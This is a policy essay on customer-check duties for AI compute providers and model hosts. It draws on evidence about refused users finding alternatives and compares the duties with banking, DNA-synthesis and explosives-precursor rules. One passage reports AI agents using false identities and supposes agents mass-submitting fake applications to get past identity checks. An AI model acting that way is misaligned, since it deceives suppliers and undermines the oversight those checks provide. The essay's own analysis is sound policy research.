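Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp measured false alarms among a cloud company's real customers, but a field trial could. Several compute providers would run a classifier for six months without acting on its alerts. Meanwhile, independent researchers would rent machines through ordinary accounts and run large training jobs, small adaptations and busy chatbots, some of them disguised. The providers' staff wouldn't know which accounts belonged to the researchers. The trial would measure missed jobs, false alarms per customer and the hours needed to resolve each alert.

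Some of the planted jobs should train harmless stand-ins for dangerous models, such as a model that designs an innocuous type of protein the researchers treat as forbidden for the trial. If staff could pick these out without reading code or data, a general duty to detect dangerous training would be much more reasonable. If they could tell only that a customer was training a model, lawmakers could sensibly require providers to identify and report large customers, but not to judge what those customers are making.

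Researchers could test a model host in a similar way by uploading stand-ins under uninformative names. They would measure how many the host found, how long it took and how many ordinary uploads it delayed. They would need to report results for image generators and biology models separately, because a host could be good at finding one and poor at finding the other. For small jobs, the false-alarm rate matters most. A rate near one in 100,000 could make routine screening practical, whereas a rate of one in 100 would leave staff with the 10,000 false alerts in the example above.

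## Whether refused users can go elsewhere

A supplier that correctly identifies a dangerous customer and closes the account may delay that customer by only a day. If another supplier takes them on, the project continues there, where the first supplier can no longer see it. A refusal can still help if the alternatives take money, time or skill that the customer doesn't have, or if looking for another supplier exposes the customer to the authorities.

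### Alternatives for a compute customer

How easily a customer can replace a compute provider depends mostly on the size of the job. The table below assumes H100 chips that run at 40% of their top speed and rent for $5 an hour.

| Job | Chip-hours | Rent | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting a model (10²⁰ FLOP) | 70 | $350 | Almost any GPU cloud, or a single chip of one's own |
| Training a mid-sized model (10²⁴ FLOP) | 700,000 | $3.5 million | Many specialist and foreign clouds |
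| Training a leading model (10²⁶ FLOP) | 70 million | $350 million | A few very large providers, or one's own data centre |

Someone with a $350 computing job can try another provider the same afternoon, so refusing them achieves little unless all providers apply the same rule or tell each other whom they have refused. A customer with a $350 million job has to find another company with thousands of chips free for months and negotiate a contract.

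The largest jobs are also harder to move to **another country**. The United States and China control roughly 90% of the computing power used for the most advanced AI, according to The National Law Review, and data centre projects elsewhere mostly rely on Nvidia's chips. Smaller jobs can run in more places. Even a large customer may find enough computing power abroad, as Tencent reportedly did in Japan. BIS's November rule now covers many such rentals, including ones spread over linked data centres, but it is too soon to tell where the customers will go next.

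A customer can also use **its own chips**. Companies that can't buy them legally may turn to smugglers, as the Super Micro indictment alleges. Prosecutions cover only the schemes that authorities discover, so we can't tell from them how many chips get through. Large Chinese developers can legally use Huawei's chips instead. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports that Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) trained GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, without any Nvidia chips. A small group would find it much harder to use its own chips, since it would need thousands of them and somewhere to run them.

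Many people can run small AI jobs on computers they already own. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, a study of AI-generated sexual images on 4chan, report that a popular image generator needs 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, which an ordinary gaming computer may have. A video generator needs about 24 gigabytes, which many users' computers still lack.

Finally, the customer may settle for **a smaller job**, such as adapting an open-weight model instead of training a new one. The lowest price for using a model with GPT-4's level of ability fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens (word fragments) in three years, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly half of open-source AI projects never reach production* (2026), which summarises a Mozilla report. This doesn't measure training costs directly, but part of the fall probably comes from smaller models reaching the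 same standard, and those are usually cheaper to train too.

A refused user could also spread a large job over many small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that this is feasible for a well-resourced developer, but that the extra cost rises steeply with scale.

### How soon an open model catches up

A customer who can't train a model may be able to wait and download an equivalent one. Sebastian Raschka, an AI research engineer, measures this wait by comparing each major open-weight model's release date with the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a fixed index. Most gaps were between two and six months, according to a December 2026 summary of a Gigazine report. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model at the time, came out 64 days after a closed model with the same score.

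Government testers have found somewhat longer gaps. The National Law Review reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading models in May 2026. In July it judged GLM-5.2 comparable to a model released about six months earlier. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates a lag of four to seven months in cyberattack skills, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it had fewer scenarios to test.

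The lag limits how much time a refusal can gain:

**time gained ≤ the shorter of (time to find another supplier, time until an equivalent open model appears)**

If a refused customer would need a year to build its own cluster, but an open-weight model with the ability it wants comes out after five months, the refusal delays the customer by five months at most. This limit doesn't apply if the customer wants a specialised model that nobody else is likely to publish, such as one trained on secret laboratory data.

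The practical delay can be longer than the measured lag. Raschka starts counting when a closed model becomes publicly available, so he leaves out any time its developer held it back. Open-weight developers also don't always publish a model's parameters when they announce it. The research firm RedMonk found that the gap between announcement and release is generally growing, increasingly for commercial reasons, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

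The best open models are also hard to run. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a set-up with at least 64 AI chips for running it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On a widely used index, the best open model that fits on one chip scores 23 points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on one server scores 10 points below. Someone who downloads the largest model will therefore usually need a compute provider. At $5 per chip-hour, 64 chips cost $320 an hour, which a small criminal group could afford for a few days. That rental would be far below the thresholds Egan and Heim proposed for customer checks.

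Nobody can take back a model's parameters once they are published, so AISI describes their release as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A model host's refusal is therefore most useful before the model has spread.

### What happened after Civitai's ban

Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, after users had already downloaded many copies. *Deepfakes on Demand* found that users had downloaded the models in its sample almost 15 million times, an average of about 440 times each. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 33,804 add-ons for imitating real people among 221,304 files on Civitai, and points out that the ban did not affect copies people already had.

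By that July, users had re-uploaded about one in ten of the deleted models to Hugging Face, by 404 Media's count. The copies didn't appear in searches for a celebrity's name, so users had to know about a separate website that matched the old names to the disguised files. This probably put off some casual visitors. But the people who saved the models may have started with the most popular ones, so the re-uploaded tenth could have met much more than a tenth of the demand. The reporter could find only copies listed on that website, so others may have survived elsewhere.

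For the 4chan study, Cui and colleagues spent 41 days in early 2026 collecting links to 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexually explicit. Nearly all the links led to one archive of models that other sites had removed. Of the models shared there, 99.6% came originally from Hugging Face or Civitai, and 63% had disappeared from the original site at least once but remained available through other links. Cui and colleagues conclude that hosts should focus on stopping harmful models before they are published.

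The 63% figure is not the share of all deleted models that are still available, because the researchers started from links that still worked and would have missed any model that had disappeared completely. They also withhold the archive's name to avoid sending it visitors, so readers can't judge whether an American or European court could shut it down.

The study's other findings suggest that a ban on models of real people would help only some victims, even if no copies survived. Non-celebrities accounted for 56% of the 24,105 sexual images and videos. Abusers used to need about 20 photographs to build a model of a particular person, but some tools now need only one photograph and no special model. SDXL, the image generator for which people most often share celebrity add-ons, produced 36% of the celebrity images but only 18% of the others. Many victims who aren't famous would benefit more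 if hosts restricted general tools for undressing people.

A refused user may find a substitute on the same site. In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a model advertised for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the same uploader still offered several other models without safeguards. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that most of the uploaders it had identified in 2025 still seemed to have accounts in June 2026, though Hugging Face had removed some or all of their files. These cases show that deleting individual models has limits, but not what a thorough removal would achieve.

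### Users who depend on a host

Some people can't use a model unless somebody else runs it for them. Civitai let users offer rewards for models and images, which served people who lacked the skill or time to make their own. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 of these requests, posted between October 2023 and January 2025, and confirmed that 323 sought images or models of real people, though not all of these were sexual. Someone who pays for this help is more likely to give up after a refusal than someone who can train a model at home. AI Forensics' test apps attracted about a thousand requests in a week, which also suggests that many people prefer a tool that works in the browser.

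Businesses struggle to run open models too. Help Net Security reports that only a little over half of the organisations that use them have put them into regular service, and that projects completed with an outside vendor reach that stage more often. However, companies have to worry about security, compliance and maintenance, most of which an abuser who wants a few pictures can ignore.

An unskilled abuser can also ask a skilled one for help. On the 4chan board, people post a photograph and say what they want, and other users with the right hardware and models make it for them. A refusal would therefore stop fewer people than the number who can't run a model themselves. A small group makes much of this material, and its most prolific member produced 780 items, about 3% of the total. If a host or the police stopped one of these users, many requests might go unanswered.

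### Returning under another name

A refused customer can also return to the same supplier under a different identity. KYC checks rely on each account having a real person or company behind it who will face consequences for misuse. A stolen passport or a newly registered company can satisfy a careless check, and the records then point to the wrong person.

AI agents weaken the assumption further. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had used false identities. An agent that can fill in forms could submit hundreds of applications with little human effort, so a check that stops 99% of false ones might still let several through. Egan and Heim's scheme applies only to very large customers, so it wouldn't catch an agent that needs only a few chips.

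False identities are harder to maintain for large rentals. A company that wants to rent 10,000 chips has to produce a large sum of money, explain where it came from, and send people to negotiate. A well-funded criminal group or a government could set up a convincing company, as Avellar and Grunewald warn, but most individuals couldn't.

### Who gives up and who is only delayed

Supporters of supplier duties argue that a control is worthwhile if it stops careless people and slows down capable ones, even if it doesn't stop every refused user. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, makes a similar point about models without safeguards. According to Stokel-Walker, he thinks determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is different from making such models available to everyone.

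Refusing users can reduce harm even when they can go elsewhere, especially when they are individuals or small groups. A teenager who wants a sexual image of a classmate may lose interest if the first few apps refuse, which would spare the classmate completely. A small group planning a cyberattack may find another model within days, but each new account or request for help gives the police another chance to notice. A delay of several months may also give software companies time to fix the flaws the group wanted to exploit, though the delay is worth less if nobody uses it to improve defences.

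Refusing service is much less likely to stop well-funded states. They can buy chips through front companies, build their own data centres, or have domestic developers do the work. Ansari considers existing controls on running models inadequate against such states, and cites an argument that restricting open models without controlling hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. Export controls may still slow a state's AI industry by making computing scarcer and more expensive. That can be a reasonable aim, but it is different from preventing a particular weapons project, which may need only a small part of the state's computing power.

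### Data that would settle the question

For model hosts, researchers could follow a group of models before and after removal. Files have fingerprints, so hosts could count downloads of exact copies on several sites without learning who the users were. The share of downloads that moved would be:

**share moved = extra downloads elsewhere ÷ downloads lost at the original host**

If removing a model from Hugging Face reduced its downloads there by 1,000 a month and increased downloads of copies on other sites by 150, then 15% of the lost downloads would have moved elsewhere. Researchers should compare removed models with similar ones that stayed online, because interest in most models fades anyway. Their count would miss altered copies and privately shared files, so the true share could be higher.

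Downloads alone wouldn't show whether abuse had fallen, because one skilled user may serve hundreds of others. Researchers would also need to count new images on forums like the one Cui and colleagues studied, and ask people who support victims whether they see fewer cases.

For compute providers, the most useful data would be on what refused customers did next. Providers could compare lists of refused and new customers through private set intersection, the method Egan and Heim suggest for catching split jobs, and report how many reappeared, how soon, and how large their new rentals were. BIS could similarly track companies refused licences under its November rule. The results would need to separate small and large accounts. If most refused small customers found a new provider within a day while most large ones still had none after six months, that would support a duty limited to large customers.

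## How know-your-customer rules work in banking, DNA synthesis and chemicals

Banks, DNA suppliers and sellers of certain chemicals already check customers to prevent crimes those customers might commit. Banks have followed detailed laws on identifying customers for decades. American DNA suppliers began checking voluntarily and now face government rules, and chemical sellers in the EU have had duties aimed at preventing homemade explosives since 2014. The results of these checks are the best available guide to what similar checks by AI suppliers might achieve, though none of these businesses sells anything quite like computing power or a downloadable model.

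### What a bank has to find out

Banks check their customers mainly to prevent money laundering, which means disguising the source of criminal money so that criminals can spend it safely. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes the international standards. Its 40 recommendations aren't law, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them. FATF also lists countries that fall short, which makes foreign banks wary of dealing with them. The main American law is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress extended after the September 2001 attacks and again in 2020. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) enforces it.

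When a furniture importer opens an account with an American bank, the bank first confirms that the company exists by checking its name, address and tax number against registration papers or a database. For a personal account, it would also need a date of birth. The bank also compares the names with the Treasury's sanctions lists.

The bank then has to find the importer's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Since 2018, American rules have required banks to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a company, directly or through other companies, and one person who runs it. If a holding company owns 60% of the importer, and a woman in Miami owns half of the holding company, her share is:

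**0.60 × 0.50 = 30%**

The bank must therefore identify her. If the holding company owned only 40% of the importer, her share would be 20% and the bank could leave her out. Five partners with 20% each could all stay off the form unless one of them ran the business. Egan and Heim propose the same 25% limit for compute customers, so their scheme would have the same gap, although they would also ask who exercises substantial control.

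A bank may usually accept what a customer says about its owners unless it has reason to doubt the answer. Congress voted in 2021 to create a federal register of owners that banks could consult. But in March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners, so the register is little help with domestic shell companies.

The bank then rates the customer's risk. FATF wants banks to spend most of their effort on the customers most likely to launder money, so the bank asks what the account is for and how much money will pass through it. A teacher's salary account gets a low rating. A business that handles a lot of cash and sends it abroad gets a higher one, and may have to show where its money comes from. FATF also wants a senior manager to approve accounts for senior foreign politicians, who have more opportunity to take bribes.

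The rating affects how closely the bank monitors the account. If the importer said it would pay Vietnamese suppliers $50,000 a month, but deposits $900,000 in cash and sends it to an unrelated company in Cyprus, the bank's software should raise an alert. An employee then looks for an innocent explanation, such as the sale of a warehouse.

If the employee doesn't find one, the bank files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN. Banks must generally do this within 30 days of detecting suspicious activity involving $5,000 or more, and they may take another 30 days if they can't identify a suspect. The law protects a bank from being sued over a report and forbids the bank from telling the customer about it. The bank may keep the account open, and police sometimes ask it to so that they can see where the money goes.

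A separate rule requires banks to report large cash transactions even when they suspect nothing. It covers any customer whose cash transactions total more than $10,000 in a business day, even if they are spread across several branches or accounts, as Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* explains. Splitting deposits to avoid the report is itself a crime.

### What the reports produce, and what they cost

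American banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In fiscal 2025 they also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. About 335,000 banks, casinos, money-transfer firms and other filers have registered with FinCEN, and 464 law enforcement, regulatory and security agencies can search the reports.

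Investigators use this information a lot. According to FinCEN, 2,795 people convicted in FBI cases that year had been the subject of at least one report. At the IRS's criminal branch, the main suspect in 88.6% of new investigations had already been reported. Guy Ficco, the branch's head, told Accounting Today that such data is "often the first signal that something isn't right".

But only 11.7% of the branch's investigations started from a report. In the rest, investigators already had a reason to look at the suspect before they searched the database. The 88.6% figure also includes routine cash reports, which a busy restaurant may generate every week. The reports therefore seem to work better as a record for investigators to search than as a way to alert them to new suspects.

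Banks can also freeze money after a theft. Victims of online fraud and their banks reported $362.6 million in losses to a FinCEN rapid-response programme in the same year. Foreign partners froze $182.2 million of that money, and victims got back $95.5 million. This is a good result for financial crime, but it depends on a victim noticing the theft and reporting it quickly, and nobody involved in ordinary money laundering has a reason to report it.

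There are no official figures for the total cost of compliance. A 2023 Forrester survey for LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, estimated that spending on financial-crime compliance was $61 billion a year in the US and Canada and $206 billion worldwide. LexisNexis may benefit from a large estimate, and the figures also include sanctions checks. In a 2020 report on 11 banks, the US Government Accountability Office found that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act accounted for about 2% of operating costs at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. FinCEN says that recent deregulation has saved $10 billion, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026).

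Fines can reach billions of dollars. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly all of it on TD Bank, which paid about $3 billion in total, including penalties from the Justice Department and other regulators. TD Bank had identified its customers and owned monitoring software, so it formally had the required system. But it had excluded most of its transactions from monitoring for years, and three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. In 2023 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance agreed to pay about $4.3 billion over similar failures and sanctions violations.

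### The critics of bank checks

Ronald Pol, a policy researcher, made the best-known attack on these rules in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020). He estimated that they affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that banks and other businesses spend over a hundred times more on compliance than the authorities recover from criminals. In round numbers, the authorities recover about $3 billion a year, criminals make about $3 trillion, and compliance costs about $300 billion:

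**share recovered: $3 billion ÷ $3 trillion = 0.1%**

**cost per dollar recovered: $300 billion ÷ $3 billion = $100**

Nobody knows how much money criminals make, so the true share could easily be several times higher or lower than Pol's estimate. Even if it were ten times higher, criminals would still keep 99% of their money. Other estimates are also small. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime suggested in 2011 that governments seize or freeze about 0.2% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. Europol found that EU countries confiscated about 1.1% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014.

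Another criticism is that banks report too much. Előd Takáts, an economist, showed why in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). A bank that fails to report a launderer may pay a huge fine, whereas a bank that reports an innocent customer loses only the time it takes to write the report. If *p* is the chance that a customer is laundering money, *F* the fine for missing a launderer and *c* the cost of a report, the bank saves money by reporting whenever:

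**p × F > c**

If a bank faces a $10 million fine for failing to report a guilty customer, and each report costs it $1,000, it pays to report anyone with more than a one in 10,000 chance of being guilty. Raising the fine to $100 million lowers that threshold to one in 100,000. The authorities then receive more reports but learn less from each. Takáts suggested lower fines and a small fee for every report.

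Data from the banks fit this account. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them in *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). The banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, so roughly 96% of the alerts did not result in a report. At the typical bank, the authorities followed up on about 4% of the reports. The rest may still be useful, because investigators can search the database of reports without contacting the bank.

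Banks file some reports without alleging anything suspicious. FinCEN's guidance asks them to report every cannabis business they serve, including those that obey state law. In about 80% of these reports, the bank records only that the customer sells cannabis, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025). In another 13%, the bank says it has ended its relationship with the customer.

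Banks also refuse whole groups of customers, a practice known as de-risking. Checking a small money-transfer firm thoroughly may cost more than the bank earns from it, so the bank may close the account without finding out whether the firm is honest. In 2015 Merchants Bank of California stopped serving firms that carried a large share of the money Somali Americans sent to their families. The US Treasury's *De-risking Strategy* (2023) found that the practice mainly affects small money-transfer firms, charities that work in dangerous places, and foreign banks that do little business with the US. De-risking can also push payments into channels that the authorities can't see.

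A compute provider would face the same incentives. A small foreign laboratory that spends $20,000 a year renting chips might bring in less profit than it would cost to investigate its owners properly, so the provider might turn it away.

### What the recovery figures leave out

Defenders of bank checks say the checks work mainly by deterrence, which the recovery rate doesn't measure. The sums that authorities seize don't include money that criminals never made because laundering it looked too risky. If the rules reduced $3 trillion of criminal income by even 5%, they would prevent $150 billion, 50 times what Pol says the authorities recover.

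The argument is reasonable, but the 5% is only an illustration. Nearly every country has adopted similar rules, so researchers have no comparable country without them. They could instead study the fees that professional launderers charge, since a criminal who pays 15% of the proceeds to a launderer gains less from the crime. A higher fee would suggest that the checks are working, while a falling fee would suggest that launderers have learned to avoid them. Professional launderers do have plenty of business. In August 2025, FinCEN warned banks that Mexican drug cartels were using Chinese money-laundering networks.

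Recovered money is also a poor measure if the main purpose is to catch people. Over three years, an average of 88.6% of the prosecutions recommended by the tax service involved a reported suspect. These cases had a 98% conviction rate and an average sentence of 42 months. But FinCEN doesn't say how many of the suspects would have escaped without the reports, and nobody can work this out from the number of cases in which investigators looked at the reports.

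For AI suppliers, deterrence matters more than recovery because the harm from a biological attack can't be reversed the way stolen money can be returned to victims. A rule that caught no one but deterred half of those who would otherwise have attempted an attack would be very valuable. But its results would look the same as those of a rule that deterred nobody because nobody was trying.

### Checks on synthetic DNA

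Researchers order synthetic DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want, written as a string of the letters A, C, G and T. The supplier builds the molecule and posts it to them. Someone could misuse this service to order parts of a dangerous virus or the gene for a toxin.

Careful DNA suppliers compare each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. According to Gammack in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, if the sequence matches something of concern, they look into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make it. A match doesn't prove bad intent, because vaccine researchers also order parts of dangerous viruses. The customer check helps the supplier judge whether this buyer should have the sequence.

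Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, wants Congress to make these checks compulsory. Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning away a sale, so a supplier that skips it can win business from those that screen. In June, scientists, security experts and former White House officials also called for compulsory screening in an open letter published by GEN (2026).

The US government issued its first guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010 as voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In October 2023, after several rounds of public comment, HHS published a revised version, the *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023). President Biden's executive order on AI that month called for screening to become a condition of federal research money. The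 resulting framework of April 2024 required federally funded life scientists to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screened, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement, and suppliers waited 18 months for it.

The White House published the new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, and it will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements. Researchers with federal life-sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of worrying sequences and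 test the screening systems, so suppliers will no longer vouch for their own screening. The systems will send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve.

The main penalty falls on the buyer. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be barred from it for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. A false claim of compliance can also lead to a case under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. These penalties are serious for a university, but the policy doesn't cover privately funded companies. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may screen everyone for convenience, but NTI points out that nothing requires them to.

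Congress could close this gap. In January, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would make the Commerce Department require screening by all gene synthesis suppliers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has a similar bill, but neither had become law when NTI wrote in mid-November. Hopkins (2026) notes in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could also affect foreign suppliers that want to keep selling in the US.

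Screening still doesn't cover the whole industry. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of companies that agree to screen, has long said that its members have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. This is the group's own estimate, is several years old, and leaves out some sellers of shorter DNA strands. Even if the figure is right, a buyer refused by a careful supplier can try companies outside the consortium, and a share of capacity doesn't show how many of those there are.

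Outside tests have found that some suppliers filled orders they should have questioned, and that some screening software missed sequences that AI tools had redesigned, though its developers later improved it. No public figures show how many dangerous orders the checks have stopped. Serious attempts are probably very rare, so a supplier might screen for ten years without receiving one.

### Explosives precursors in the EU

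Many homemade bombs contain explosives precursors, chemicals that also have ordinary uses in homes, farms and workshops. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) bars members of the public from buying or possessing the most worrying ones above set concentrations. A weaker product may still clean or fertilise well enough while being much less useful for a bomb.

Each EU country can choose to license some of these sales, up to a higher concentration limit. An applicant must show a real need and a safe place to store the chemical, and the authority also considers criminal convictions and whether a weaker product would do. It must refuse if it has reasonable grounds to doubt the applicant's purpose. A licence lasts three years at most. The regulation allows no licences for four chemicals, on the grounds that the public has no legitimate use for them above the limit. The European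 Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists 16 member states that ban sales to the public and eight that have a licensing system. The entries for Austria, Germany and Spain cite a law but don't show which option each country chose.

When a licensed member of the public buys the chemical, the shop checks the buyer's identity and licence and records the amount sold. It doesn't have to assess the buyer's reason for wanting the chemical, because the licensing authority has already done so.

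Businesses don't need a licence, so the seller has to ask them more questions. It must get proof of identity from the buyer's representative, along with the company's name, address, tax or registration number, line of business and intended use. It must then decide whether the use fits the business. An order that might make sense from a farm supplier would not make sense from a dental practice. The seller keeps this information for 18 months. It doesn't have to repeat the checks for a year if the customer's orders stay much the same.

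A seller must report a suspicious transaction, even one it refused, within 24 hours of deciding that it is suspicious, to a national contact point that is open day and night. Grounds for suspicion include a buyer who can't explain the intended use, refuses to prove their identity, wants an unusual quantity or insists on paying in an unusual way. The seller may refuse the sale, but the regulation doesn't require it to. This reduces the pressure to refuse whole groups of customers, since an honest seller can report its doubts and leave the police to investigate.

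The regulation treats online marketplaces differently from shops. A marketplace must tell its sellers about the rules, help them comply, and detect and report suspicious transactions. It doesn't have to check buyers' identities itself, and it has no general duty to monitor everything on its site. The regulation doesn't make it liable for missing a suspicious sale if it had reasonable procedures.

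Member states set their own penalties, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Europe has had no equivalent of TD Bank's fine to show sellers how seriously they should take the rules.

There is little evidence on how well the rules work. An earlier regulation with similar aims applied from 2014. According to a European Parliament summary, it reduced the amount of precursors on the market and increased reports of suspicious transactions, disappearances and thefts. Companies in the supply chain reported no significant disturbance or losses. But terrorists still used homemade explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017. The EU concluded in the 2019 regulation that the earlier controls hadn't adequately kept the chemicals from criminals.

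More reports could mean that sellers had become more alert or more people were trying to make bombs. The European Commission consulted the public on the current regulation in 2025 as part of an evaluation. According to its *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025), the Commission planned to propose a revision in 2026.

| | Banking (US) | Synthetic DNA (US policy of 2026) | Explosives precursors (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
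| What the seller checks | Identity, owners, expected use of the account | Identity, and the sequence in each order | Identity, and a licence or business use |
| What prompts a closer look | Unusual payments, high-risk customers | A match with a sequence of concern | Unusual quantity, unclear purpose, refusal to prove identity |
| Who receives reports | FinCEN | Federal authorities such as the FBI | National contact point, within 24 hours |
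| Main penalty | Fines, up to billions of dollars | Loss of federal research funding | Set by each country |
| Results so far | Many reports and convictions, but perhaps 0.1% to 1% of criminal money recovered | No public count of attempts stopped | Fewer chemicals on sale and more reports, but attacks continued |

### What AI suppliers can see

The value of each kind of check depends on what the seller can find out. A bank sees the amount, sender and recipient of every payment, and a DNA supplier sees the whole sequence a customer orders. Compute providers and code hosts each see only part of the information a similar check would need.

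| Supplier | Knows the customer | Sees what it supplies | Can withdraw it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Yes | Each payment, but often not its real purpose | Can freeze money still in the account |
| DNA supplier | Yes | The exact sequence | No |
| Chemical seller | Yes, for restricted chemicals | The chemical and the quantity | No |
| Compute provider | Yes, for large customers | The amount of computing and roughly the type of job | Yes, though the customer may keep the finished model |
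| Code host | The uploader's account, but usually not the person downloading | The file, but not always what it can do | Can delete its own copy only |

### The closest match for a compute provider

Most proposals for checking compute customers borrow from banking. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, describes a scheme in which a cloud company would tell the government if a developer used far more computing than its stated project needed. This is similar to a bank reporting a small shop that deposits millions.

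The cloud industry is also easier to supervise than banking. The technology newsletter Interconnected pointed out in 2023 that the US has more than 4,000 banks but only a handful of clouds that matter for AI. Neoclouds have made the market less concentrated since then, but it still has far fewer companies than banking. The large clouds already serve banks, so they know how to handle demanding compliance rules.

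The comparison between banks and compute providers is weakest for monitoring. Payments connect people, so an investigator can follow money from a drug dealer to a shell company to a house and find other suspects along the way. Chip-hours lead only to the customer who paid for them. Banks have also learned what suspicious payments look like from thousands of proven laundering cases. Compute providers have hardly any proven cases of dangerous training to learn from, so they would have to guess what suspicious use looks like.

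Banks are worse at detecting crime when the sums are small. In the 2025 fiscal year, bank reports were linked to 47.6% of the FBI's active investigations into organised drug crime but only 15.1% of those into international terrorism. One likely reason is that an attack can cost very little, and a few hundred dollars look like ordinary spending. Someone who adapts a model on a single rented chip would be just as hard to notice. The 30 days a bank has to file its report would also be too long for such a job, which takes about three days.

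The newsletter Interconnected argues that a customer's identity matters more than the amount of computing, since the government would want to know about even a tiny job for a terrorist group. Banks apply the same reasoning and identify every customer. Cloud providers that did so would have to abandon Egan and Heim's threshold and identify even students who rent a single chip, while the terrorists they were looking for would probably give false names. The newsletter also suggests reporting any unknown customer who suddenly starts using AI chips, but many new start-ups fit that description.

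A compute provider's position is closest to that of a company selling explosives precursors. Both supply something with many legitimate uses, know how much they have supplied, and can't see what the customer makes with it. The chemical seller therefore asks a business who it is, what it does and what it wants the product for, then checks that the answers are consistent. A compute provider could do the same with a large customer. A biology company that rents 5,000 chips and says it is training a video generator should expect further questions, which the provider could ask without reading any code. The provider could also report its doubts without having to decide alone whether to close the account.

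Unlike a chemical seller, a compute provider can also cut off the supply halfway through a job. But the analogy with chemical sales fails for small jobs. EU law lists particular chemicals and sets a concentration limit for each, which separates products that might help a bomber from those that probably won't. An hour on an AI chip is the same product whatever the customer does with it, so a provider can only limit quantity, and small dangerous jobs fall below the limit.

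The banking practice of checking who owns a corporate customer would still be useful for cloud providers. Chemical sellers ask for a company's name and tax number but not its owners. That wouldn't be enough for cloud providers, because a foreign government or criminal group can set up a company to rent thousands of chips. For this reason, BIS already expects data centres to check owners under its November 2026 rule.

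The other feature is a lawful way to share information. American law lets banks tell each other about suspected money laundering, and more than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so. It also lets the authorities ask all participating institutions whether a particular suspect has an account. In the 2025 fiscal year they made 1,065 such requests, covering 6,883 people and companies, and received 64,259 positive responses. A similar system could help find a customer who splits a job among several clouds, and would ease Egan and Heim's concern about competition law. It would work best when the police already had a suspect, so it wouldn't require providers to search innocent customers' jobs.

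Banks' secrecy about reports would be harder for cloud providers to copy. A bank can't tell a customer that it has reported them, but Heim and colleagues want customers to be able to appeal against a provider's decisions. A provider could keep reports secret and still allow appeals if customers could appeal only against account suspensions and the reason given for a suspension didn't reveal the report.

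### The closest match for a code host

A code host, like a DNA supplier, can examine an item before passing it on. It can compare an uploaded file with known harmful ones, much as a supplier compares a sequence with a list. Either method can miss something new that does the same harm. But biologists have had decades to work out which viruses and toxins are dangerous, and NIST will maintain an official list. No comparable list exists for AI models, and a host often has to run a model to find out what it does.

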